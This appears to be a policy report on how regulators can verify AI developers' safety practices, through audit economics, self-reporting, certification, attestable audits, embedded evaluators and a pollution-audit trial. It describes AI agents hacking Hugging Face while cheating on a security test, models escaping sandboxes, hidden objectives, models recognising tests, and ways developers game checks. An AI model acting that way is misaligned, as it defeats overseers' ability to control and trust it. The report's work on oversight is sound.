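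Auditing 100 developers costs $200 million. Permitting a non-adopter costs society an expected 0.65W, or $65 million, so the audits are worthwhile only if they would catch more than three non-adopters. The regulator prefers not to audit at all if fewer developers lie, and audits everyone if more do, which makes lying unprofitable. In equilibrium, about 3% of developers (0.02/0.65) are non-adopters, and the regulator audits just often enough to leave developers indifferent between adopting and lying.

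Raising the fine here reduces how often the regulator audits but doesn't change the violation rate. For developers with a cost of 0.4V, raising the fine to 2V lowers the equilibrium audit rate from 35% to 11%, but 3% of developers still don't adopt. The higher fine makes lying less attractive, so the regulator can audit less, and it does so until lying is as attractive as before. The violation rate depends only on the cost of an audit and the harm that an audit prevents, and halving the cost of an audit would halve the violation rate.

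A regulator that keeps the fines has more reason to audit, because each liar it catches also brings in money. If it valued a fine of 2W as highly as preventing harm, it would audit as long as more than 0.8% of developers lied. Kotowski and colleagues suspect that many agencies come closer to maximising revenue than compliance. This incentive could help keep audits going, but an agency that depends on fines may also prefer punishing violations to preventing them.

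The usual remedy is for the regulator to commit to an audit rate before developers decide. With a fine of 2V and a rate just above 11%, every developer with a cost of 0.4V adopts. Society gains $5 million from each, or $4.8 million after spending about $0.2 million on audits. Without commitment, the 3% of developers who don't adopt reduce the average gain to $2.8 million. A law could create the commitment by fixing the share of claims that auditors must examine, requiring a public random draw to select them, and giving the auditors money that the regulator can't spend on anything else.

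Commitment also makes fines useful again. In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) study a regulator that announces how often it will audit each kind of report. They assume that the people reporting then settle on the equilibrium that is worst for the regulator. Even so, heavier penalties or cheaper audits can only help the regulator. They also find that, under certain assumptions, the regulator gains nothing by waiting to see the reports before setting its audit rates. This suggests that a law with fixed rates need not put the regulator at much of a disadvantage.

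Lin and colleagues find that an auditor always does better, by its own standards, if it announces how intensively it will inspect than if it keeps its plan secret, as regulators often do to catch people unprepared. Those standards include revenue from fines and inspection costs as well as compliance. If the auditor cares enough about revenue, it commits to fewer inspections, and the operator removes people's data less thoroughly. A commitment therefore helps the public only as far as the auditor's aims match the public's. The regulator should in any case announce only the audit rate, not which developers it will visit, because a developer that knew it would not be audited this year could skip the practice.

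Fines also have a diminishing effect in the unlearning model. In simulations based on a small program that recognises handwritten digits, the thoroughness of unlearning rose quickly as the first fines took effect, then levelled off because further unlearning reduced the program's accuracy more and more. In the model, an auditor may also inspect less when many people request deletion and fines are high, since operators then unlearn so poorly that violations are easy to detect. Lin and colleagues think this is consistent with recent Chinese rules that require fewer audits, although the rules may have changed for other reasons.

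### Checking only the tempting claims

Reports can save a regulator money by showing it which developers it doesn't need to audit. Economists call the general problem costly state verification, and *Optimal Regulation and Information Institutions with Hidden Network Equilibria* traces it to work by Townsend in 1979. The standard example is a loan. A borrower owes $60 and earns either $100 or $40, but the lender can't see which without paying $5 to check. If the borrower reports $100 and repays in full, the lender has no reason to check, because overstating income would only make the borrower pay more. A borrower who earned $100 could gain by reporting $40, so the lender checks every report of $40 and takes whatever the borrower has. If income is low one year in five, the lender spends an average of $1 a year on checks, compared with $5 if it checked every report.

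AI developers are most tempted to lie by claiming that they have adopted a safety practice or that they have had no incidents. A regulator can accept an admission of non-adoption without an audit, since a false admission would harm only the developer that made it. But most AI developers may claim adoption. If 97 out of 100 do, accepting the other three reports without checking them avoids at most three audits.

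Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, show how a regulator can encourage violators to confess without weakening deterrence. In their model, the regulator examines some people and fines the violators it catches. Violators will confess if they can then pay slightly less than the fine they could expect on average. Kotowski and colleagues give the example of a $1,000 fine and a 10% chance of detection. The expected fine is $100, so a violator would rather confess and pay $99. Breaking the rule costs almost the same as before, so people are no more likely to break it, but the regulator no longer has to examine those who confess.

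This fits the earlier case in which a dangerous system did harm of only 5W. The regulator would permit non-adopters anyway, and a fine of 0.5W for non-adoption brought the cutoff to the efficient 0.60W. If the regulator cannot check everyone, it can audit 25% of developers and fine the non-adopters it finds 2W, which keeps the expected fine at 0.5W. Suppose 30 of 100 developers have costs above 0.60W and don't adopt. Without confessions, the regulator needs 25 audits. If it offers a guaranteed fine of just under 0.5W to non-adopters who confess, all 30 do, and it audits a quarter of the other 70, which takes 17 or 18 audits. At $2 million per audit, this saves about $15 million. The regulator also learns which 30 developers lack the practice and can watch their systems more closely.

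A company that confesses pays just under $50 million for certain, instead of facing a one-in-four chance of paying $200 million. Kaplow and Shavell count this as a second benefit for people who dislike risk. The smaller sum is also easier to collect from a company that doesn't have $200 million.

Developers may have several kinds of lapse to report. In an earlier version of the paper, Kaplow and Shavell (1991) derive how often the regulator should examine each kind of report. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer pays nothing if it reports full compliance, $20 million if it admits a minor lapse and $50 million if it admits a serious one, and that the most it can ever pay is $200 million. The regulator should then examine 25% of developers that report full compliance, 17% of those that admit a minor lapse and none that admit a serious one. A developer with a serious lapse expects to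 pay $50 million whichever report it files, so it has no reason to lie. The regulator needs to check some admissions of minor lapses because a developer might admit a minor lapse to hide a serious one.

The scheme still depends on audits. If the chance of examination fell to zero, the expected fine would be zero and nobody would pay anything to confess. The scheme also makes the commitment problem worse. When it works, every violator confesses, so the auditors examine only developers that have complied and never catch anyone. A finance ministry could easily conclude that the audits are a waste of money.

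Violators must also know what they have done before they can report it. Kaplow and Shavell argue that their results also hold for accidents, as when a firm takes precautions against a chemical leak and reports any leak that occurs. But a firm usually notices a leak, while an AI developer may need monitoring to detect an incident. Like immunity, a lower penalty for self-reporting does little to make the developer pay for that monitoring.

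### Certifying every developer

A regulator could instead require every developer to provide proof from a source the regulator trusts. *Optimal Regulation and Information Institutions with Hidden Network Equilibria* compares such certification with random audits of reports. In its model, which isn't about AI, a regulator wants to direct a public service to one of two groups of producers but doesn't know which group needs it. A spokesperson for one group always wants that group to receive the service. The regulator can either pay for a certificate that shows which group needs it, or ask the spokesperson and audit the answer with some probability.

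Let G be what the spokesperson gains from a lie that nobody detects, F the fine for a lie that an audit exposes, and δ a safety margin by which the truth must be the better choice. The lowest audit rate that works is

(G + δ)/(F + G).

A developer caught lying loses what it gained and also pays the fine, so the required audit rate has the same form as 0.85V/(0.85V + F), the rate that makes lying worthless to AI developers, with the safety margin added to the numerator. If a lie would gain $30 million, the fine is $200 million and the margin is $5 million, the rate must be at least 35/230, or about 15%. At $2 million per audit, the expected cost is about $300,000, so a certificate saves money if it costs less than that. Even if the regulator doesn't know how much a lie would gain, the required rate is always at least δ/F, the margin divided by the fine, which is 2.5% here. A certificate that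 costs less than 2.5% of an audit is therefore cheaper whatever the gain.

A certificate for an AI safety practice would probably not be cheap. If certifying a developer takes as much work as auditing it, auditing a random share of developers costs less than certifying all of them. Certification is more attractive when the regulator can't commit to its audits, or when fines are small and the audit rate must therefore be high. This comparison assumes accurate audits, collectible fines and a law that binds the regulator to its audit rate.

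The choice of method can also affect how much risky activity the regulator should allow. Certification costs the same however much is at stake, but the audit rate rises with the gain from lying. In the version that the paper solves fully, the regulator therefore discourages the activity more under audited reports than under certification, even though it learns the same facts either way. A similar effect is possible for AI, because a developer has more to gain from a false claim when a release is more valuable, so more audits are needed.

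Instead of checking, a regulator could ask two well-informed people the same question and pay both if their answers agree, but the paper doesn't count such payments as a reliable substitute for verification. Telling the truth is an equilibrium, because someone who expects the other person to be honest loses the payment by lying. However, the two could also collect the money by giving the same uninformative answer every time. Two people who talk to each other and work for the same AI developer seem especially likely to agree on the convenient answer.

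### Letting developers choose their own rules

In *The Economics of Regulating AI*, a Wall Street Journal article of March 2026, the Harvard economist Roland Fryer proposed another way to learn from what developers do. The regulator would offer two tracks. On the first, a developer gets lighter compliance duties in return for full transparency to a certified auditor. On the second, it can keep its secrets but must pay for all the harm it causes. The regulator can tell safe developers from risky ones by the track they choose, because a safe developer has little to fear from the auditor, while a risky one would rather face liability than exposure.

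Some invented figures show what the proposal requires. Suppose an accident would do $400 million of harm, and its probability is 1.25% for a safe developer and 10% for a risky one. The expected harm is then $5 million for the safe developer and $40 million for the risky one. The transparent track costs any developer $3 million, and the auditor detects 80% of risky developers and penalises them $60 million each. A safe developer pays $3 million on the transparent track and expects to pay $5 million under liability, so it chooses transparency. A risky developer would expect to pay $51 million on the transparent track, so it chooses liability at $40 million.

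If the auditor detected only half of the risky developers, the transparent track would cost them an expected $33 million, and they would choose it too. The menu therefore works only if the audits are competent, though it saves the cost of auditing developers on the other track.

It also needs developers that can pay for the harm they do. If each had only $100 million in assets, liability would cost the safe developer an expected $1.25 million and the risky one $10 million. Both would choose liability, so the regulator could not tell from the choice which one was safe. The risky developer would also pay for only a quarter of the harm it caused. This is a serious problem for the most capable AI systems, whose worst accidents could cost far more than their developers own.

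Fryer's menu sorts developers by a type that is already fixed and that they know. A developer that is new to the field may not know how risky its own system is, and one that wrongly thinks its system is safe will choose the transparent track and learn from the auditor that it is not. A developer can also qualify for lighter duties and then cut back on its safety practices without being seen, so the auditor on the transparent track would have to keep checking.

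### Enforcing a requirement from test results alone

*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* examines what a regulator can achieve without inspecting the developer. In its model, a provider pays an entry fee and chooses a licence, which caps the price of its service based on how the system performs in tests. The regulator tries to design the licences so that providers that meet the requirement can expect to earn back the fee, but those that don't can't, whichever licence they pick. Non-compliant providers would then choose to stay out of the market.

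*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* proves that this is possible only for certain requirements. Each provider's system produces test results with some probability distribution, and certain distributions count as non-compliant. Suitable licences exist if and only if every random mixture of non-compliant systems is also non-compliant and a technical condition about borderline cases holds. The non-compliant distributions then form what mathematicians call a credal set.

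A provider can pass a safety test by mixing models that each fail it. Suppose a regulator requires a model to refuse at least 80% of dangerous requests about biology and at least 80% of those about hacking. One model refuses 95% of the biology requests and 70% of the hacking requests, and another does the reverse, so both fail. But a provider that sends each request to one of the two at random refuses 82.5% of each kind and passes, though neither model has improved. An attacker who keeps trying will soon reach the model that is weaker on their kind of request.

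A checklist often has this weakness, even if each item would be enforceable alone. The regulator can fix this by treating every mixture of failing models as a failure, but it would then exclude an honest provider whose single model refuses 82.5% of requests in each subject. It can instead require an average refusal rate of, say, 85% across the two subjects. Neither of the failing models nor any mixture of them would pass, but a model that refused every biology request and only 70% of hacking requests would.

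Licences of this kind separated a compliant model from a non-compliant one in an experiment on classifying birds in photographs. The non-compliant model often relied on the background, such as water behind a waterbird, to classify the bird. As test results accumulated, the compliant model's licence grew to the maximum value of 250, while the non-compliant model's never recovered the entry fee of 15. The regulator had defined the forbidden behaviour in advance as a set that included mixtures. The theory also assumes that providers respond rationally to expected profit and know how their own systems will perform.

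In the release model, an adopter gets a clean report 95% of the time and a non-adopter 85% of the time. Suppose a licence is worth at most V, the value of release. An entry fee of 0.85V then removes a non-adopter's expected profit and keeps it out without any audit. But the fee leaves an adopter with only 0.10V to pay for the practice, the same cutoff as under reporting. The fee therefore stops non-adopters from releasing dangerous systems, but it doesn't make a practice that costs 0.4V worth adopting.

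Even this fails if developers can train their systems for the test. A developer that skips the practice gets a clean report 85% of the time without such training and 97% of the time with it. By mixing the two approaches, non-compliant developers can match the honest adopter's 95% exactly. No licence that depends only on the test report can then exclude them and admit the adopter, so the regulator has to examine what the developer did.

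## What can be checked inside a frontier AI developer?

Some safety practices change how a model behaves, so a checker can detect them by testing the model. Others leave evidence only in training logs, records of decisions or data on chip use. The audits in the earlier examples had a fixed cost and a known error rate. At a real AI company, both depend on where the evidence is and how easily the developer can make it look better before a checker arrives.

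### Where the evidence is

| What the checker must see | Example of a practice | Evidence of adoption | How a developer could seem to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's behaviour | Training the model to refuse dangerous requests | High refusal rates on private tests of the version that customers use | Train on likely test questions, or submit a safer version for testing |
| The weights (the numbers that training adjusts) | Measuring the model's internal activity for signs of deception | An outsider repeats the measurement on the released weights and gets the same result | Train the model until the measurement looks right |
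| Training code and logs | Keeping graders away from the chain of thought | Code and stored records of what each grader received | Show the clean training runs and leave out the others |
| Staff and internal records | Delaying a release until the safety team approves it | Dated decisions that match what staff say in separate interviews | Write the approval afterwards, or choose which staff the checker meets |
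| Hardware | Declaring every large training run | Records that account for all the chips' working hours | Leave some chips off the register |

Tests of behaviour need the least access, but they are easy to misread. A model that refuses to explain how to make a weapon may lack the knowledge or may be withholding it. The difference matters if someone steals the model or finds a wording that gets past the refusal. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that developers should report tests of the model both with and without its safeguards. They found that companies rarely tested both versions. A developer that trained its model to be capable and to refuse at the same time may have no version without safeguards, and would then have to build one for the test.

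Hardware records can reveal work that a developer did not declare. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method called compute accounting. A data centre registers what its chips do, and inspectors check the register, for example by re-running some of the declared work. The data centre then has to show that too few unexplained chip hours remain for a forbidden training run.

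In a hypothetical example, a developer has 10,000 chips, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can account for 6.9 million, the remaining 0.3 million are too few for a secret run that needs 2 million. But the developer could spread that run over seven months, so the inspectors would have to add up the unexplained hours over time. It could also spread the run over many small data centres, which Scher and Thiergart consider a serious difficulty. They wrote with treaties between countries in mind. Most of their methods need years of development, although they say physical inspections can often replace missing technology.

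### What tests of a finished model leave open

Innocent-looking reasoning from a finished model can't show whether graders saw the model's reasoning during training, and, as Seth and Sankarapu argue, good test results can't rule out a hidden objective. Their argument is sound for a model that hides its objective perfectly, but a model that hides it imperfectly will sometimes reveal it.

Suppose a checker thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and that a model with one would reveal it in one test out of 1,000. After 3,000 tests without a sign of it, the checker's estimate should fall to about 0.5%. If the model could conceal the objective perfectly, the estimate would stay at 10% after any number of tests. A checker who thought that the two kinds of concealment were equally likely could never get the estimate below about 5%. (These numbers are illustrative.)

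Behavioural tests are therefore worth more than the strict argument implies, but they still leave some things unchecked, and how much depends on how well models can recognise tests. Seth and Sankarapu cite experiments in which models from several leading developers distinguished tests from real use. They say they would substantially revise their view if evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives before release using behavioural tests alone.

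Aviation and medicine also rely on tests, which is one objection to their view. They reply that engineers understand fairly well how aircraft and medical devices fail, that physics and chemistry limit the conditions in which these products operate, and that nothing comparable yet limits frontier AI.

Seth and Sankarapu's remedy is to examine the model's internal activity. A *linear probe* is a simple statistical test for a pattern in that activity, such as one that accompanies deception. They cite an experiment in which probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Even that error rate would produce many false alarms if deception were rare. For example, if one response in 1,000 were deceptive, a probe checking 100,000 responses would flag about 100 deceptive ones and 1,000 honest ones, so only about one flag in 11 would be correct.

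Evidence from a blind contest to find a model's hidden objectives is harder to interpret. Teams with tools for examining the model's internal activity did much better than a team without access to data, but their advantage may have come as much from the data as from the tools.

Seth and Sankarapu propose a pilot in which a developer makes a precise claim, for example that its model reliably refuses to help with biological weapons. The developer supports the claim with a probe, with an experiment that disables parts of the model to see whether refusals stop, and with a comparison of the model before and after safety training. An outside verifier repeats these tests within a fixed computing budget, judges the results against minimum standards that the developer can't lower, and publishes the outcome even if the evidence fails. Seth and Sankarapu think parts of this are feasible today for models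 with 7 to 70 billion weights, but not yet for those with more than 405 billion.

The objection they consider strongest is that a probe might pass every check without measuring what matters, which would replace one kind of weak evidence with another. They hope that agreement between three methods will make this less likely. Even if the pilot succeeds, it will only provide evidence about what the model is like. Comparing versions from before and after training can show when a pattern appeared, but not whether a grader read the chain of thought. The training records are more direct evidence of that than the weights are.

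### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels so that readers of an audit know how much to trust it. Each level includes everything auditors can see at the level below. The costs are loose estimates.

| Level | Length and cost | What auditors see | What could still escape them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of a model through an interface; some documents and key staff; written statements about training | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
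| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's internal workings; samples of training logs; records of decisions; staff from several departments | Problems outside the samples; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, training data and detailed logs; internal messages about safety; anything else they ask to examine | Tampering with the monitoring tools or hardware; collusion between several parties |
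| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs across all systems; facilities and staff at short notice | Entirely new methods of evasion |

At level 1, auditors mostly accept what the company tells them. They can directly test a model for dangerous abilities, but for a practice such as keeping graders from seeing the model's reasoning, the audit amounts to little more than an outsider reading the company's report. Direct verification of training practices begins at level 2, where auditors base their conclusions mainly on evidence they gathered themselves.

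In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered level 1 achievable and expected level 2 to be achievable by mid-2026. They thought level 3 might be possible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, if large investments began soon. They recommended level 1 for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The error-free audit in the release model is closest to level 4, which does not exist yet.

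An auditor can also assess one system correctly but draw the wrong conclusion about the company as a whole, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. For example, an auditor might find that a company's main product is well controlled but miss an internal model with more permissions and fewer safeguards. The company might also relax a filter a week after the auditor leaves. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest that an audit's findings should lapse automatically when the conditions behind them change.

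### Attestable audits

A regulator would like to know that a developer really ran the agreed test on the real model. The developer may not want to hand over the weights, and the auditor may not want to reveal the questions, since a developer that knew them could train for them. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, address this with a *trusted execution environment*, a protected part of a processor that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter. The audit works as follows:

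1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test questions and the code that will run them.
2. The protected processor starts up with software that anyone can inspect. It creates an encryption key and signs a statement that identifies both the software and the key.
3. The developer and the auditor check that the signature is genuine. The developer then encrypts its model so that only the protected processor can read it, and the auditor does the same with the test.
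4. The processor runs the test and produces a single result.
5. The processor calculates a digital fingerprint, called a hash, of the model and another of the test. It signs a statement that links both fingerprints to the result and publishes it in a public log.
6. When a customer later uses the model on a protected processor, that processor compares the model's fingerprint with the log and stops if they differ. The customer receives a signed statement that the answer came from the tested model.

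The signature proves that a particular model got a particular result on a particular test. A developer can't submit a safer model for testing and then serve customers a different one, provided the customers also use a protected processor. The procedure also catches honest mistakes, such as releasing the wrong version.

The signature doesn't prove that the test was any good, or that the model would behave the same way outside it. A model that recognises tests can behave differently during them, so a genuine signature can accompany a misleading result. The signature also doesn't show how the developer trained the model or what other models it runs. Everyone also has to trust the company that makes the protected hardware. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the audit on hardware from several makers, so that each party can choose which signature to trust, but a flaw in any one maker's hardware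 could then leak the model or the questions.

The prototype used a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1, compressed to fit into the protected memory. The compressed model answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on a graphics chip, so an audit of a compressed model is only an approximate guide to the original.

The prototype processed 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on the graphics chip. A test of 10 million tokens would therefore take one machine about nine weeks instead of 14 hours. It would cost $580 instead of $12, although most of the difference comes from using ordinary processors rather than from the protection. Schnabl and colleagues expect that protected graphics chips could reduce the overhead to as little as five times. They also say that the preparation step, in which the processor compresses the model and signs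 a record of doing so, could cover some later stages of training. The signature could then be evidence of how a developer trained its model. However, the largest models need many chips working together, and the protected graphics chips they considered did not support this.

### Gaming repeated checks

A developer that faces regular checks can learn when they happen and what they measure. *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates a company that reports a figure in each of 12 rounds to an auditor that checks only some of the figures. The company can escape detection by exaggerating only in rounds the auditor doesn't check, or by basing its reports on so little data that an exaggeration looks like chance.

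For example, suppose a developer claims that its monitor catches 40% of staged incidents when the true figure is 35%. The auditor objects only if the gap is larger than chance would normally explain. With 1,000 staged incidents, that limit is about three percentage points, so the auditor objects. With 100, it is nearly ten points, so the claim passes.

The auditor can respond by requiring a minimum amount of data. To stop the developer from exaggerating between checks, the auditor can choose which rounds to check at random and keep them secret. If the developer exaggerates in three of the 12 rounds and the auditor secretly picks four, there is a 75% chance that the auditor checks at least one of the exaggerated rounds. A developer that knows the schedule can avoid those checks by exaggerating only in the other rounds. A rule that adds checks after a suspicious result doesn't help on its own,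 because a developer that is honest whenever the auditor looks will never trigger it.

The simulation shows which tricks are possible but does not measure how often real companies use them. Burnat and Davidson did not fit it to records of real companies, and the simulated companies follow fixed strategies instead of working out which strategy would benefit them most.

### What outsiders have seen so far

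METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, reviewed Anthropic's risk reports before anyone pledged to embed evaluators. For a review in October 2025, METR received internal documents and written answers, and interviewed key employees. For a 2026 review of a section on AI systems that automate research, METR also had five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR saw much more than the public does, but most of it was what the company wrote or said.

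Outsiders got further access after AI agents broke into other organisations' computers. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a security test. Anthropic's models escaped supposedly sealed test environments and entered real systems. METR and Redwood Research documented the Hugging Face incident together, and by October 2026 METR was also investigating Anthropic's incidents.

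In July, METR had published a proposal on what questions such investigations should address and what access they might need. Tom's Guide reports that METR's approach includes reading transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training that may have encouraged the behaviour. Such an investigation can trace an incident to a training practice, but it starts only once somebody knows that something has gone wrong.

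In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". The companies have carried out these pledges differently.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive such access. The team has six members, and Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that Anthropic staff may share almost everything with them except user data, legal matters and the models' architecture. The team has company laptops, office space and the internal tools that employees use, according to Elbadil's *أنثروبيك تمنح باحثي METR صلاحيات موظفين لتقييم نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي*. METR can publish its conclusions without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require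 METR to remove information in categories fixed in advance, but METR may tell the public that Anthropic has done so.

Elbadil describes three tiers of evaluator access at Anthropic, with METR alone at the top. Organisations in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need permission to publish. Anthropic also chose the consulting firm Accenture and is paying for its work, and the two companies already had a joint business group. Tom's Guide notes that a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter against embedding firms that have other significant business with the laboratory.

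OpenAI announced its programme a month later. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors:

- Apollo Research is to examine whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice.
- METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce is to spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests of how models behave after training.
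- Goodfire is to study models' internal activity, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

These assessors have less freedom than the METR team at Anthropic. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo's team may speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved. According to thezvi, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can still report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that this right to publicly explain the limits of Apollo's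 work is essential.

According to Boise State Public Radio, OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. thezvi welcomes the pilots but objects that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. That check is what a regulator would most want from direct verification. Part of Apollo's work may come close to it, because whether training encouraged subversion depends partly on what the graders saw and rewarded.

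A staff dispute at OpenAI may also affect what assessors learn there. In October, the company dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a reprint of a CNBC report, says that two of them believe they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If he is right, assessors will learn less from interviews at OpenAI, whatever the reason for the dismissals, because employees who are unsure of the rules will say less.

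### What access costs the developer

A developer that opens its systems to outsiders risks losing trade secrets. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) explain in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that even the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words can help an evaluator work out the model's size and design. Evaluators that work for several developers may also unintentionally carry ideas from one to another. This could happen with METR, which has agreed to work with both Anthropic and OpenAI.

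Access can also create security risks. Evaluators who learn how to get past a model's safeguards have information that criminals would want, so they can become targets themselves. METR reported two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but a nonprofit that held the secrets of several AI companies would be a more attractive target.

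Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage these risks with methods from other industries. An evaluator can run experiments through an interface that never releases the weights, read documents in a supervised room and use an account that expires. The developer can log every file the evaluator opens. These measures are better at preventing theft than at stopping an evaluator from disclosing what they remember, so Charnock and colleagues suggest confidentiality agreements for that risk.

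Setting up these protections takes time from employees who understand the systems, and a long evaluation may delay a release. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to deal with evaluators and using standard terms, so that the two sides don't negotiate each visit from scratch. They also note that two outside evaluators had less than a week to examine Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A check of past training runs could avoid some of this time pressure, because it can begin before the model is finished.

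### Confirming that graders did not see the reasoning

To verify the chain-of-thought practice, a checker would need both the code that assembles each grader's input and stored copies of the inputs the graders received. The code alone isn't enough, because the lapses at OpenAI and Anthropic were accidents their staff had not noticed.

If the records are complete and accurate, a small sample can reveal a lapse. The affected grader at OpenAI scored 1.5% of the training attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking, so a random sample of 200 attempts would have had a 95% chance of including at least one that it scored. At Anthropic, where the error affected about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, a sample of 36 episodes would have given the same chance. But if the fault at OpenAI had been in only one of 20 equally large runs, and the checker didn't know which, the sample would have needed about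 4,000 attempts. Software could search that many, or all of them, for reasoning in the graders' input.

The checker could also test the graders directly by replacing the reasoning in a stored attempt with different text, keeping the answer the same, and running the grader again. The score should change no more than it does when the grader scores the same attempt twice. This test would also detect reasoning that reaches the grader indirectly, such as through a summary passed on by another program.

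A developer could hide the model's reasoning from the graders and still train on it, for instance by discarding attempts with suspicious reasoning before grading. The checker therefore has to examine every step that determines which attempts the model learns from. It also needs a full list of training runs, which it could compare with the hours the chips ran, and a record linking those runs to the released model.

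Apollo is to receive much of this at OpenAI. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* lists relevant code and data, the results of reinforcement learning runs with the available reasoning and scores, and the ability to question versions of a model from partway through training. Apollo could probably use these to find out whether graders saw the reasoning in the runs it examines. But its access covers only agreed models and periods, and OpenAI may withhold material for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, so Apollo could miss a lapse in another run.

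## Did checking work better than reporting in other industries?

The outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI started work only in the autumn of 2026, too recently to show whether they change what the companies do. Other industries have a longer record. Researchers have compared companies' reports with independent measurements, and have compared workplaces that inspectors visited with similar ones they didn't visit. Checks revealed or prevented a good deal of harm that reports had missed. They worked much less well when the company chose its own checker, knew when the check would happen or could recognise the test.

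### Factories that hired their own auditors

In 1996, a court in the Indian state of Gujarat ordered highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year to measure pollutants in its waste water and smoke. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify an auditor that filed false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

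Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to run a randomised trial of a different arrangement, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). About half of 473 plants continued as before. For the other half, the researchers picked the auditor at random and paid a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges then repeated 20% of these auditors' readings without warning, typically about ten days later. In the second year, auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit if their readings were among the closest to the engineers', and 35,000 if they were among the least accurate.

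Near the end of the trial, the engineers also made surprise visits to some of the plants that had hired their own auditors. The trial therefore compares reports with checks, and auditors paid by the plant with auditors paid by someone else. In the table, "just below the limit" means 75% to 100% of the limit.

| | Plant chose its auditor | Researchers assigned the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of particles in smoke that were just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
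| Engineers' readings of the same pollutant that were just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles, but 59% of the engineers' readings were above it. The auditors were probably responsible for most of this gap. Plants could have caused some of it by cleaning up before the audit, but plants in both groups knew their audit dates, and false reports became rare in only one group. Audit firms that worked under both arrangements reported violations more often at the plants assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them, so the reform did not simply attract more honest auditors.

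More honest reports also led to less pollution. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that pollution at plants with assigned auditors was lower by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical variation between readings. Most of the reduction was in water pollution. Part of the difference came from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the highest readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. Duflo and colleagues think the high readings were genuine, because those plants had a history of violations.

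The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the cuts in pollution came mainly from the dirtiest plants. These plants had the most to fear from an honest report. When the regulator found pollution at more than ten times the limit, over 70% of its responses were closure warnings or orders to cut off a plant's power, compared with fewer than 10% when pollution was below one and a half times the limit. This fits the earlier argument that better information changes a company's behaviour only if the regulator acts on it.

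Duflo and colleagues tested the reform as a package, so they can't say how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but that year the study had no comparison group with assigned auditors and no bonus. Two years may also be too short to reveal every weakness, since the engineers could eventually start colluding with the auditors. About 30% of plants in each group filed no audit in a typical year. Under the old arrangement, the plants not filing seem to have included especially dirty ones, so a scheme that waits for companies to submit an audit can miss the worst offenders.

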